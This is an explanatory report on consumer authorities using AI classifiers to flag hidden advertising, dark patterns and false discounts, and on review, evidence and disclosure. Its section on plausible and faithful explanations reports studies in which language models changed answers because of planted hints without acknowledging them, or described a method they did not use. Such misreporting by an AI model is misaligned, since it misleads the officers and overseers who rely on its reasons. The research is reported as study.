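Almost all missing citations came from models that had only the names of the codes. Unclear citations persisted, mostly in gpt-5-nano's explanations. Gui and colleagues also say that models misread cues most often on hidden advertisements, at a rate of 28.57%, but this figure comes from 6 of 21 explanations by one model at one level of legal information. Across all settings, the rate was about 10% for hidden advertisements and 12% for ordinary posts. Errors on ordinary posts matter more to influencers who have done nothing wrong, because a model can mistake a friend's tag for evidence of a deal.

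These rates are rough. The assistants' alpha was low, at 0.37, and was based on only ten posts that they both assessed. The drop in missing citations from 112 to 5 is far too large for their disagreements to explain, but they may explain the small differences in the table.

A senior legal scholar on the team also read four of the explanations closely and compared them to the work of a "rather poorly performing first-year law student". All four mentioned the article that defines advertising, but they would be of little use to a court because none went through its conditions systematically and some discussed irrelevant articles.

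### Why the legal text improved the reasons but not the detection

The assistants rated the explanations' helpfulness from 1 to 5. Adding the full text raised the average rating from 3.31 to 4.37 for gemini-2.5-flash-lite and from 3.29 to 4.20 for gpt-5-nano. Detection hardly changed for gemini-2.5-flash-lite but got worse for gpt-5-nano, which identified 87% of the 127 hidden advertisements with only the names and 76% with the text and notes, or about 14 fewer. With the text and notes, gpt-5-nano was also slightly less likely to flag ordinary posts.

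Gui and colleagues suggest that the models already recognise advertising from patterns in their training data, such as promotional language and product placement, rather than simply applying the rules. The legal text then lets them cite a rule but does not change what they detect. It probably also does little for the hard cases, which are usually hard because the post does not show whether a brand paid for it, and no advertising code contains that fact.

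An authority that judged the tool by its explanations would have given gpt-5-nano the full text without the notes, because the assistants rated those explanations highest. The model would then have found 79% of the hidden advertisements, fewer than it found when given only the names.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can seem plausible to a reader without being faithful, that is, without reporting what actually produced the output. The assistants in the influencer study judged whether the reasons were helpful and legally sound, but nobody tested whether they were faithful.

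*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information in the question reaches the answer through the written steps. Reasoning is unfaithful when the model can go straight from the question to the answer without relying on those steps.

Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that one option is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

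Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint that had changed their answer in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of their final answers. An authority that saves only the final answer may therefore lose many of these acknowledgements.

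These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints are also artificial, and Barez and colleagues mention research suggesting that such tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. However, they describe a case without a hint. A model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when asked for its method, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one.

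A model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). Deciding whether an Instagram post looks like an advertisement is easy for a language model, so it may reach an answer before it writes its reasons. In the influencer study, large changes in the reasons came with small changes in the answers, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

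An authority can test its own tool in a similar way. It could remove the brand tags from the post about blue eye make-up and run the model again. If the answer changes from "advertisement" to "ordinary post", the tags mattered, and the original reasons should have included them. The authority could also add a note that an inspector already suspects the account. If the model now flags a post that it had passed, but its reasons include only the caption, those reasons are unfaithful. The authority would need to test several hundred posts and run each version repeatedly, because the model's answers vary. Even a good result would show only that the model's reasons cover the influences the authority tested.

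### Does an explanation make a flag trustworthy?

An explanation should increase an officer's confidence in a flag only if wrong flags are less likely to have one like it. Take the influencer model scanning posts of which 5% are advertisements, where 26% of its flags are correct. Suppose that 95% of its correct flags come with convincing reasons, but so do 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that a flag with convincing reasons is correct is

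(0.26 × 0.95) ÷ (0.26 × 0.95 + 0.74 × 0.90) = 27%

The officer has learned almost nothing, although the file looks much stronger. Now suppose the reasons point to a discount code in the caption, and the officer confirms that it is there and belongs to the influencer. If officers can confirm such a code for 60% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones, the chance that this flag is correct rises to 81%. The additional evidence is the discount code, which the explanation helped the officer find.

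At the screening stage, an explanation is useful mainly because an officer can check it against the text, and this doesn't depend on faithfulness. If the explanation for flagging the Academia.edu clause is that it requires no notice, an officer can confirm this by reading the clause, even if the model flagged it for another reason. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar defence of written reasoning in medicine, where a doctor can use a textbook explanation to verify a diagnosis that the model reached in another way. They warn that this can lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors.

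Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the explanation to predict what the tool will do next. A trader who rewrites a clause to meet the stated objection may receive the same flag again if something else caused it. An auditor who reads a thousand explanations that cite notice periods may wrongly conclude that the tool ignores company names.

### Should authorities use only interpretable models?

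The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Barez and colleagues present this as one way to avoid the problem of unfaithful reasoning. An explanation added afterwards is usually simpler than the model, so it must be wrong about some cases, and nobody can tell from the explanation which ones. With an interpretable model such as a points score, a trader can at least show where the authority's method went wrong.

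Ribas and Bermudez also argue that decisions about whom to monitor are more open to improper influence than formal penalties are, because the public often cannot see how regulators make them and courts often cannot review them. Even in screening, a readable rule makes it harder to hide a bad reason for choosing a trader.

The opposing argument is that models people can inspect can be less accurate. In the influencer study, Gui and colleagues also tested logistic regression, which adds up a readable weight for each word and pair of words. Its F1 of 0.88 was close to the language model's 0.93, but it wrongly flagged 27% of ordinary posts, compared with 12% for gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Among 10,000 posts of which 9,500 are ordinary, that is about 2,565 wrong flags instead of 1,140, and the influencers who received the additional 1,425 would probably not feel that a readable list of weights made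 up for the mistake. On the posts that divided the experts, the F1 of logistic regression was only 0.57. The comparison is a little unfair to logistic regression, because the researchers trained it on about 900 posts and tested it on the rest, and more examples might narrow the gap.

A well-tested opaque model can therefore be the better choice for screening, provided that a flag only leads an officer to look at the item. The authority has to have measured the model's errors on its own material, with separate results for small traders and for each language. The officer has to build the case from the contract or post and the trader's records, without counting the model's score or reasons as evidence. The argument for a readable rule is much stronger if the authority sends letters automatically, because nobody looks at the item first. It is also stronger when only the trader's own records can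 verify a flag, because an officer then has to trouble the trader to find out whether the model was right.

For contract clauses, an authority can often combine the two. It could ask a language model three narrow questions: who may terminate the contract, whether the clause states any grounds, and whether it requires notice. A fixed rule would then flag the clause if the trader may terminate and either the grounds or the notice is missing. The model may misread the clause, but an officer or the trader can check each answer against the text and see exactly how the answers led to the flag. Young mentions similar research in which a model translates a question into a small program that a computer then runs. As Young notes, this approach does not work for open-ended questions. It could establish that a contract has no notice period, but not whether a design would mislead the average consumer.

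## Checking a flag and securing the evidence

After a classifier flags a shop, someone at the authority has to decide whether to pursue it. If they do, they need evidence that will still convince a judge after the shop has changed its page. Rossi and Parkin asked their nine interviewees what they need from software for this work. Three were from consumer agencies, three from data protection agencies, and one each from a policy-making organisation, a non-governmental organisation and a business. All came from the EU, and the researchers found them through personal contacts and recommendations.

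The video interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers asked about each person's work and tools, then presented three kinds of detector for discussion: public "walls of shame" that anyone can add examples to, programs that search websites using fixed rules, and tools that use large language models. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and compared their results.

### Rough leads and court-proof evidence

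The interviewees would accept a rough tool for screening. One consumer official said that an authority could not fine 30,000 businesses in a hundred years, so it mainly needs an indication of where to look. The interviewees wanted much more from anything that later supports a fine, because it has to hold up in court. They wanted to trace every result back to the page it came from, including any changes a person had made. They wanted outsiders to be able to repeat the analysis, which is one reason several preferred open-source software. They also wanted case material to stay confidential, and none of them thought that a legal process could rely on software alone.

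An authority can use a rough tool to flag pages, but it has to capture them well enough for a court from the first visit. If a shop removes its timer on Tuesday, an officer who opens the flag on Wednesday has only what the software saved. Good captures need not cost much, since 10,000 pages at 5 megabytes each take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Yet Rossi and Parkin found that the academic tools they examined usually don't record when they collected a page.

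Two interviewees praised the reasoning of language models, while others were more sceptical. One official found it "very hard" to take the output at face value, and interviewees reported errors such as a tool wrongly flagging information as missing. A consumer official was surprised that a model had found more possible dark patterns than staff had on the same websites. This official did not always agree with the model but often found its suggestions worth considering.

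The two officials were partly talking about different uses. A model that points an officer to a restarting timer is no longer needed once the officer sees the timer, so nobody has to defend the model in court. If the authority offers the model's output as proof, it has to explain how the model produced that output and perhaps run the model again, possibly years later. Newer models may invent fewer problems than those the interviewees had tried by early 2025, but a supplier can still withdraw a version before an appeal reaches a judge.

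Nine interviews can show what some practitioners need, but not how common each view is. People who recommend each other may also think alike. Rules on evidence differ between member states, and the researchers didn't disclose the interviewees' countries, so readers can't tell which requirements come from national law and which from habit.

Decided cases suggest that evidence does not have to be technically sophisticated. Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, examined seven dark-pattern cases, four from European data protection authorities and three from the United States. They inferred that people had examined the interface in all seven. In its decisions against Google and Facebook, the French authority described the steps a user had to take to refuse cookies, without including screenshots. The FTC's case against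 the phone company Vonage also drew on customer complaints, internal emails, staff training materials and records of calls, most of which a crawler could not have collected.

### From a flag to a case file

If a detector flags a Warsaw shop that advertises a lamp at 20% off until midnight, the software should save the full page, its source code and the exact time, then save them again after the deadline. A missing time zone can ruin this evidence. If the crawler runs in Tallinn and records its second visit as 00:10, the time in Warsaw was 23:10 and the offer had not yet expired. The software should also calculate a hash of each file, a short string of characters that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. The authority has to store the hash where nobody who can edit the file can also replace the hash. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, so it would not reveal the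 mistake about the time.

For some practices, the authority has to record the whole journey through a website. *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* (2023), a study of the process for cancelling Amazon Prime, criticises research on dark patterns for relying on screenshots and similar static evidence. A video with a list of every click can show that a customer had to get past several other pages to reach the final cancellation button, which a picture of the button can't show.

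The file also needs to record the browser and its version, the type of device, the language, the apparent location, whether the visitor had logged in, and the version of the detection software. If the software uses a language model, the file also needs the model's instructions and original answer. Websites show different pages to different visitors, and Rossi and Parkin's interviewees said that some businesses block traffic from government networks. Investigators get around these blocks with virtual private networks, which make a visit appear to come from somewhere else. If nobody records that the visit to the lamp page went through Germany, the shop can reply that its Polish customers never saw the timer, and the authority will not be able to reconstruct what happened.

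A second person should then repeat the check on another machine without the detector, which may make the same mistake again, such as confusing two sizes of the same lamp. The second check can miss a design that the detector correctly flagged, because shops often test designs by showing them to only some visitors. If half of all visitors see the timer, three new visits will all miss it one time in eight. The officer should keep the failed attempts in the file, since a trader who finds out they were left out will have good reason to doubt the rest of the evidence.

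Before the authority requests the trader's records, it has to establish who the trader is. One of Rossi and Parkin's interviewees treated the output of investigative software as a hunch and would still get a certified document from the website registry. An officer who skips this step may send the request to the wrong company. The request should name the product and the dates, because a demand for "all pricing data" may bring thousands of rows that each side reads differently, as happened with Deghi's spreadsheet. The request also alerts the trader to the investigation, so the authority has to complete the captures before sending it.

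A lawyer can then match each element of the legal rule to a piece of evidence and note what is missing. This step has failed if the file contains "false urgency, score 0.94" instead of evidence that the lamp was still available on the same terms after midnight. The interviewees used software to prepare for this assessment, but not to make it.

At every stage, the authority needs a log of who changed what, when and why. If the crawler reads a price of €80 as €800 and an officer types the right figure over it, the original reading is lost, and the shop can fairly ask what else officers have changed. The officer should keep both figures and sign the correction. The log should also record who has opened the file and which outside services have received any of it. Putting emails from an inspection into a public chatbot leaks them, even if the chatbot summarises them accurately. One interviewee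 recommended using language models only in closed environments, and another advised against training them on sensitive material.

*EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in November that it be allowed to investigate and fine traders directly in large-scale cases. If EU lawmakers agree, a good log will matter more, because Commission officials might have to defend captures that a national authority made.

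### How much review improves the flags

Few flags need such a file, because an officer should reject most of the wrong ones first. The influencer model scanned 10,000 posts, of which 5% were advertisements, and produced 465 correct flags and 1,303 wrong ones. The effect of the officers' review depends on how many of the wrong flags they confirm, so the table varies that share and assumes that they confirm 95% of the correct ones.

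| Wrong flags that reviewers confirm | Correct cases confirmed | Wrong cases confirmed | Share of confirmed cases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 442 | 65 | 87% |
| 20% | 442 | 261 | 63% |
| 50% | 442 | 652 | 40% |
| No review | 465 | 1,303 | 26% |

Careful reviewers turn a list that is mostly wrong into one that is mostly right, but they also reject 23 advertisements by mistake. Reviewers who accept half of the wrong flags still improve the list, but most of the people on it have done nothing wrong. To reach the 95% threshold used earlier for a fine, reviewers could confirm no more than 23 of the 1,303 wrong flags, or 1.8%. That would be hard when an Instagram post doesn't show whether anyone paid for it.

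A second reviewer helps less than a fully independent check would, because both reviewers see the same post, and an enthusiastic fan's post that misled the first may well mislead the second. If the second reviewer also confirmed 95% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones, and made mistakes independently of the first, 99% of the cases both confirmed would be right. If the second reviewer instead confirmed half of the 65 wrong cases that the first had let through, the figure would be about 93%. Checking the brand's payment records would help more than having a third person read the caption.

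### Do people notice when the software is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission by confirming a wrong flag despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by ignoring a breach because no flag appeared. Reviewing flags can correct only errors of commission.

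The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The effect can be modest. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy, and found that 143 members of the public (9.0%) and 20 cadets (3.9%) followed incorrect advice from an algorithm. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, known as algorithm aversion. In a consumer authority, officers would be dismissing correct flags, which is easy to imagine when three out of four flags are wrong.

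Some experiments have found no automation bias. In two of them, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not defer unduly to the algorithm. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants tended to follow predictions of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

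*'Just like I thought'* (2023) found a related pattern among police officers. The researchers gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, varying whether the advice matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed advice that confirmed what they already thought. Explanations had no effect on their trust.

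If a consumer authority's classifier has picked up its officers' habits, such as suspecting brand tags, reviewers will find its flags convincing because they share those habits. Human review is therefore weakest at catching mistakes the classifier has copied from people.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied real decisions by American staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. However, they had other information about the family, and an officer who sees only a caption and a flag has much less to check the flag against.

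None of these studies tested consumer officials. Their results suggest that reviewers probably don't accept everything a program flags, but an authority can't learn from them whether its own staff confirm 5% or 50% of the wrong flags.

### When human oversight makes matters worse

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that most of them depend on people judging when an algorithm is right, which people struggle to do. They discount accurate advice and rely on inaccurate advice. American judges, for instance, often depart from algorithmic recommendations, but this typically makes their decisions worse. Green's larger objection is that a promise of human oversight can legitimise a faulty tool. The agency adopts the tool because a person will check the results, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

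The table is a partial answer to Green, since even poor review raised the share of correct cases from 26% to 40%. But this holds only if the authority treats a confirmed case as it would have treated a raw flag. No sensible authority would open investigations on raw flags when 74% of them are wrong, but it may feel entitled to investigate those an officer has confirmed. Poor review would then expose 652 influencers who broke no rule to investigations they would otherwise have escaped.

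Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to show that the planned oversight works, and should submit this evidence to public scrutiny. As a start, ACM and UOKiK could publish the share of their tools' results that staff reject.

### Time, blind checks and the power to overrule

Reviewing flags properly is slow. If one officer has a 40-hour week for all 1,768 flags, each gets 81 seconds, which is hardly enough to watch a video and listen for a spoken disclosure. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises research finding that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance on software, and *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that reducing operators' mental load lessens automation bias.

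The officer could instead spend ten minutes on each of 240 flags. At the careful rates in the table, that would yield about 60 correct cases and nine wrong ones. Rushing through the whole list might yield 442 correct cases and 652 wrong ones. Some authorities might prefer the longer list for warning letters, but the shorter one is clearly better for investigations, because few authorities could pursue even 60 cases. Authorities would need a defensible way to choose the 240, such as a random draw, because some countries require the selection to be transparent so that no business appears to be an unfair target, according to Rossi and Parkin.

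The authority can use blind checks to test its reviewers, mixing items it knows to be lawful into the flags without telling them which they are. Twenty items are enough to expose a serious problem, because reviewers who wrongly confirm 5% would confirm about one of them, and those who confirm half would confirm about ten. The items have to resemble the detector's real mistakes. A genuine timer whose promotion schedule officers have verified is a good test, but a page with no timer is too easy. The authority should also include known breaches, to catch reviewers who have become used to rejecting everything.

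Officers can also record their own view of a page before they see why the software flagged it. This keeps the software from influencing their first reading, but it takes longer and won't remove biases that the officers and the software share. It probably makes most sense for cases that could lead to an inspection or a fine.

Reviewers need to be able to reject a flag with no more justification than confirming one requires. If a confirmation takes one click and a rejection takes a written explanation and a manager's signature, a tired officer will confirm the flag. Requiring a short reason for either choice removes that incentive and gives the authority a record to check later. Since people also overrule software wrongly, a colleague should review a sample of the rejected flags too.

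The person who runs the blind checks should also be able to suspend any letters or investigations that start from the tool's flags. If the checks show that reviewers are confirming flags on half of the lawful items, overruling single flags will not solve the problem, because the reviewers can't tell which ones to overrule. The suspension should last until the authority has improved the detector, found better evidence or given its reviewers more time.

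## Deciding what to disclose about the tool

An authority that audits its software and tests its reviewers learns how often each is wrong, but traders, consumers and judges know this only if the authority tells them. It can publish five things about a tool, each of which helps different people and carries different risks.

| What the authority publishes | Who gains | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
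| That the tool exists | Traders, journalists and courts, who otherwise don't know what to ask about | Very little, though some traders may start blocking crawlers |
| What it looks for | Traders who want to comply, and consumers, who can report what the tool cannot see | Some traders will disguise the practice instead of stopping it |
| How the authority selects traders | Traders who suspect unfair targeting | Traders outside the selection learn that nobody is checking them |
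| How often the tool errs | Anyone who has to decide how much a flag is worth, including the authority's own officers | Staff time for the audit, and embarrassment if the results are poor |
| Its code or model | Researchers who want to test it, and authorities that want to reuse it | Traders can adjust their pages until they pass, and suppliers may lose trade secrets |

### Arguments for openness and for secrecy

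If an authority explains how it selects traders, it can show that it is impartial. Another danger, besides favouritism, is that authorities may target certain practices simply because "some tools may be easier to build than others", as one consumer official warned Rossi and Parkin. Suppose one shop runs a false countdown timer, while a competitor signs people up by telephone for subscriptions they never asked for. The subscriptions probably do more harm, but a crawler can detect only the timer. If the authority writes only to shops with timers, their owners can fairly ask why it leaves the competitor alone. An authority that has to publish its reasons for choosing timers must justify the choice by more than the fact that it already has a tool to detect them.

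Outsiders also need information to check the tool. O'Shaughnessy summarises research that divides accountability into three parts: someone provides information about a system, a forum evaluates it, and consequences follow. A developer that does all three has a conflict of interest, and so does an authority that audits its tool in private and decides alone whether the results are good enough. Publishing an error rate provides only the information, so a court, a parliament or an audit office still has to be able to make the authority act on it.

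Openness can help the authority too. Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance at ACM, told Digital Government that the Dutch register had prompted ACM to decide what it counts as an algorithm and to update its internal list. In its checklist, UNCTAD advises agencies to explain a tool's limitations in plain language. It also expects openness to increase public trust, though that probably depends on what the authority has to report.

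The main argument for secrecy is that businesses could evade a tool if they knew how it worked. ACM board member Martijn Ridderbos said in the same interview that ACM's oversight could suffer if everyone knew exactly how some of its algorithms worked. Rossi and Parkin report that some businesses may write code that is hard for software to read, and their interviewees thought that others might move their deceptions from the page to the server. An authority may also have to keep an investigation confidential or protect a supplier's trade secrets. These are good reasons to withhold some information, but not all of it.

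### How much each argument justifies hiding

A trader who learns what a tool looks for can either obey the rule or hide the breach. In the Algorithm Register, ACM states that it looks for unusually high energy tariffs. A supplier can avoid being flagged by charging less, which is what ACM wants. A tool that searches for set phrases is easier to fool, because a shop can reword a false deadline. An authority can therefore announce that it is checking for false deadlines but keep its list of phrases secret.

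Thresholds are worth hiding for a similar reason. Suppose a discount checker ignores differences of up to 3%, to allow for mistakes in reading prices. If a coat's lowest price was €80, a shop that knew the threshold could advertise it as "down from €82.40" without risking a flag. The authority can disclose that it allows a margin without giving the figure. It can also publish how many of its flags were wrong, because shops can't use that number to avoid being flagged.

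If the authority publishes the share of breaches that the tool misses, a trader might decide to take the chance, but one who regularly advertises false discounts takes that chance many times. Even if the tool caught only one false discount in ten, a shop with 50 of them would have just a 0.5% chance of avoiding every flag, assuming the misses were independent. In practice they may not be, because a tool that cannot read one of a shop's pages may fail on all of them. A list of the page designs that defeat the tool would therefore be much more useful to a dishonest trader than an overall figure, and the authority should show it only to an outside auditor.

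Confidentiality protects the names of complainants and traders under investigation, and the dates of future checks. Much of this is sensitive only for a while, so the authority can often delay publication instead of refusing it. Once a sweep is over, it can explain how it chose the shops. It can publish yearly totals of flags and errors without naming anyone, although in a market with three suppliers readers might guess whom a flag concerned. The public needs less detail than a trader who faces a penalty and asks for its own case file.

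A supplier's trade secrets may cover the code and the model, but the number of flags that officers reject describes the authority's own work. A contract could still forbid the authority to publish that number, so the authority should settle whether it can do so before buying the software. The UK government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), suggests going through the standard's questions with a reluctant supplier, as they require only a general description of the tool.

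The practitioners who preferred open-source software also told Rossi and Parkin that maintenance costs discourage authorities from releasing their own code. Publishing the code works best for simple rules. If a program only compares two prices, shops can run it on their own pages and correct their mistakes before the authority finds them. But publishing a learned classifier that scores the wording of a page lets a shop keep rewriting a misleading message until the score is low enough to avoid being flagged.

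The British guidance also allows a public body to leave out details of the technical design or data that would help someone avoid detection, though the body may still be able to explain how staff use the output. It recommends publishing a record with some fields redacted and a brief explanation, rather than publishing nothing. Cases in which a body cannot safely publish anything should be unusual, such as when the tool's existence has to stay secret. The CMA could hardly argue this about its AI agents, because it has already announced them.

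### The SyRI judgment

The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on the Dutch government's decision to keep almost everything about a detection tool secret. The government used the tool, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), to find possible fraud involving benefits, taxes and labour law, not breaches of consumer law. Civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them.

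Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, could ask the minister for social affairs to run SyRI. The law let them combine 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts and education. An agency replaced the names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. Each risk indicator that applied added points, and less probable indicators added more. A total that reached a fixed cut-off produced a "potential hit". The agency then restored the names, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided who was worth investigating. The minister issued a risk report on each of these people and could keep it for up to two years. Nobody had to tell people about a report unless they asked.

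The state kept SyRI's model and indicators secret, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. This secrecy made SyRI harder to defend. The state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing records and did not learn by itself, but the court said it could not tell whether this was correct, because the state had given it no information that it could verify.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology for it. But it found that the SyRI legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and therefore violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report when they could not know what had produced it. SyRI had also run only in what officials called problem districts. Nobody could check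 whether it was biased against poor people or immigrants without access to the indicators. Analysts checked the hits for mistakes, but the court considered this insufficient because their selection method was also secret.

Secrecy was only one reason for the ruling. The court also found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not use, and no independent body reviewed a project before it began. The court suggested that other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy, but did not specify which would have been enough.

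The court did not prohibit risk profiling. It distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had compared a limited set of data using objective criteria. It did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law, or whether the legislation violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. It also refused to order the state to disclose the model, partly because the claimants could seek it through a separate administrative procedure, so they won their challenge to the SyRI legislation without seeing the model.

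A consumer authority that collects prices from public web pages intrudes on private life far less than SyRI did, so a court might accept more secrecy from it. This difference would shrink if the authority combined an influencer's posts with tax or payment records. Either way, an authority that tells a judge its tool is simple or accurate has to let someone verify the claim.

### What the public registers contain

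The number of ACM algorithms in the Dutch register has grown quickly. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs counted two in an earlier letter. By February 2026 there were 15, which according to Digital Government made ACM a frontrunner among Dutch regulators. By June there were 18.

The entries typically disclose that a tool exists and roughly what it does. ACM's entry for its scan of online posts describes the method but identifies the data only as "Online resources". The Algorithm Register's *Price announcement algorithm* describes a classifier that ACM uses in competition cases to search messages for price announcements, which companies can use to coordinate their prices. ACM trained it on sentences that staff had identified as price announcements. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and inspectors see the messages that pass a cut-off, which the user chooses and the entry doesn't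 disclose.

Neither entry contains an error rate. Spijker explained that ACM rewrites sensitive entries to avoid revealing sources or specific methods, but this doesn't justify leaving out accuracy figures. ACM could publish the share of messages that inspectors found irrelevant without revealing any website or search term. According to both entries, inspectors check the output. Far less depends on these tools than on SyRI, but here too outsiders cannot see how well the checking works.

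ACM has put all 18 tools in the category "Other algorithms" and none in "Impactful algorithms". It has left the impact assessment field empty in 16 entries. Public bodies may interpret the categories differently, since one has classified a tool for drawing statistical samples as impactful. None of ACM's entries describes the software that checked shops for countdown timers in 2023, perhaps because ACM no longer uses it.

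Records in the British register have a short first tier for the general public and a more detailed second tier for readers such as journalists and civil society groups. In June 2026, the register's website, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations. They included the Food Standards Agency and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, but not the CMA, so the register had no accuracy figures for the CMA's tools.

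The CMA's absence does not prove that it has broken a rule. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, a policy from December 2024 determines which organisations and tools must have a record, and the standard is only recommended for the broader public sector. The guidance says the standard is most relevant to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting people or organisations. An agent that helps choose which businesses receive warning letters could well qualify, but the CMA might answer that its lawyers make those decisions. It could still publish a record voluntarily, and most teams need only three to five hours to write one once they have the information.

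### A model disclosure for a discount checker

The table shows what an imaginary authority could publish after using software to check discounts at 50 online shops. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Disclosure (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| The tool | A crawler saves product pages every day. A language model finds the prices and matches the products, and a fixed rule compares the prices. |
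| What it looks for | "Before" prices that are higher than the lowest price of the previous 30 days. It cannot detect unclear conditions. |
| Why the authority chose discounts | Consumers sent 620 complaints about discounts last year. They sent 840 about unwanted subscriptions, which this tool cannot find, so four officers investigate those by hand. |
| How it selected shops | It drew 30 shops at random from the business register and added the 20 with the most complaints. It checked 20 products at each shop. |
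| Flags | Of the 1,000 products, 500 carried a discount. The tool flagged 90 of these. |
| Wrong flags | Officers compared all 90 with the saved pages and the shops' price records. They confirmed 72 and rejected 18, so precision was 80%. The tool had confused two products in 11 cases and misread a price in 7. It wrongly flagged about 4% of correct discounts. |
| Missed cases | Officers checked a random sample of 200 of the 410 unflagged discounts and found 4 that the tool should have flagged. This suggests about 8 in total. Recall was therefore about 90%, with a plausible range of 81% to 95%. |
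| Differences between traders | Officers rejected 10 of the 25 flags on small shops and 8 of the 65 on larger ones. They now check every product match at small shops by hand. |
| What happened next | The 72 confirmed flags concerned 14 shops. The authority sent letters to 11 and opened investigations into 3. A confirmed flag is not a finding of an infringement. |
| What the authority withholds | The margin it allows for errors, the times of its visits and the page designs the tool cannot read, because traders could use them to avoid flags. The names of the 14 shops, because the cases are confidential. The product-matching code, because it is the supplier's trade secret. |
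| Who checks the withheld parts | The national audit office has tested the whole tool, publishes its conclusions and can require changes. |
| Next audit | The authority will repeat these checks within a year, or sooner if it changes the language model. |

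## What the law requires before a flag can support a penalty

The law requires little of software that only selects traders for investigation, but much more if the authority uses the software's output as evidence. In a case that ends in a fine for the Warsaw lamp shop, for example, the software might only have selected the shop, with officers then proving the breach from saved pages and the shop's promotion schedule. The stricter requirements would apply if the authority used the output as proof, for instance by alleging that 412 of the shop's timers restarted when officers had checked only 50.

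In the EU, most of these requirements come from the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 41, on good administration, gives people the right to be heard, to see their file and to be given reasons for decisions. It mentions only EU bodies, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, requires national authorities to give similar guarantees when they enforce EU law. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing before a court, and Article 48 the presumption of innocence.

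Stricter rules apply if a fine is criminal in nature, whatever national law calls it. Under the *Engel* judgment (1976) of the European Court of Human Rights, judges look at the national label, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. The Court of Justice took the same approach to consumer law in *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023). AGCM had fined Volkswagen €5 million for advertising diesel cars as green when they were rigged to pass emissions tests, and for selling them. Italy classed the fine as administrative, but the Court held that it was criminal if it was meant to punish and was severe. Deghi's €2 million fine would probably count as criminal too.

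The law requires less procedure for small penalties. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a tax surcharge of about €309 without an oral hearing, although it classed the surcharge as criminal.

### Lawful collection

*Discussing The Legitimacy of Digital Market Surveillance* (Goanta and Spanakis, 2022) distinguishes monitoring, in which an authority studies a whole market, from investigation, in which it examines particular traders. The EU regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities gives these authorities powers to obtain data in any format, inspect premises and make test purchases under a false identity. The regulation does not mention web scraping, but Goanta and Spanakis argue that scraping can fall under the power to obtain data or the power to inspect.

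That argument works better for investigation than for monitoring. The power to obtain data covers information related to an infringement, but an authority that scans 10,000 shops does not yet know of one. It can better argue that it needs no special power to read a page that any customer can open. This second argument does not cover pages behind a login, or countries where the law requires a specific legal basis for everything an authority does.

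Individuals have more protection than companies at this stage. An influencer's posts are personal data even when public, so the authority needs a legal basis for collecting them, usually a public task laid down in law. It must also limit what it collects and how long it keeps it. The authority may break these rules if its crawler saves an influencer's holiday photographs and the names of everyone who commented on them, even when the influencer did fail to disclose an advertisement.

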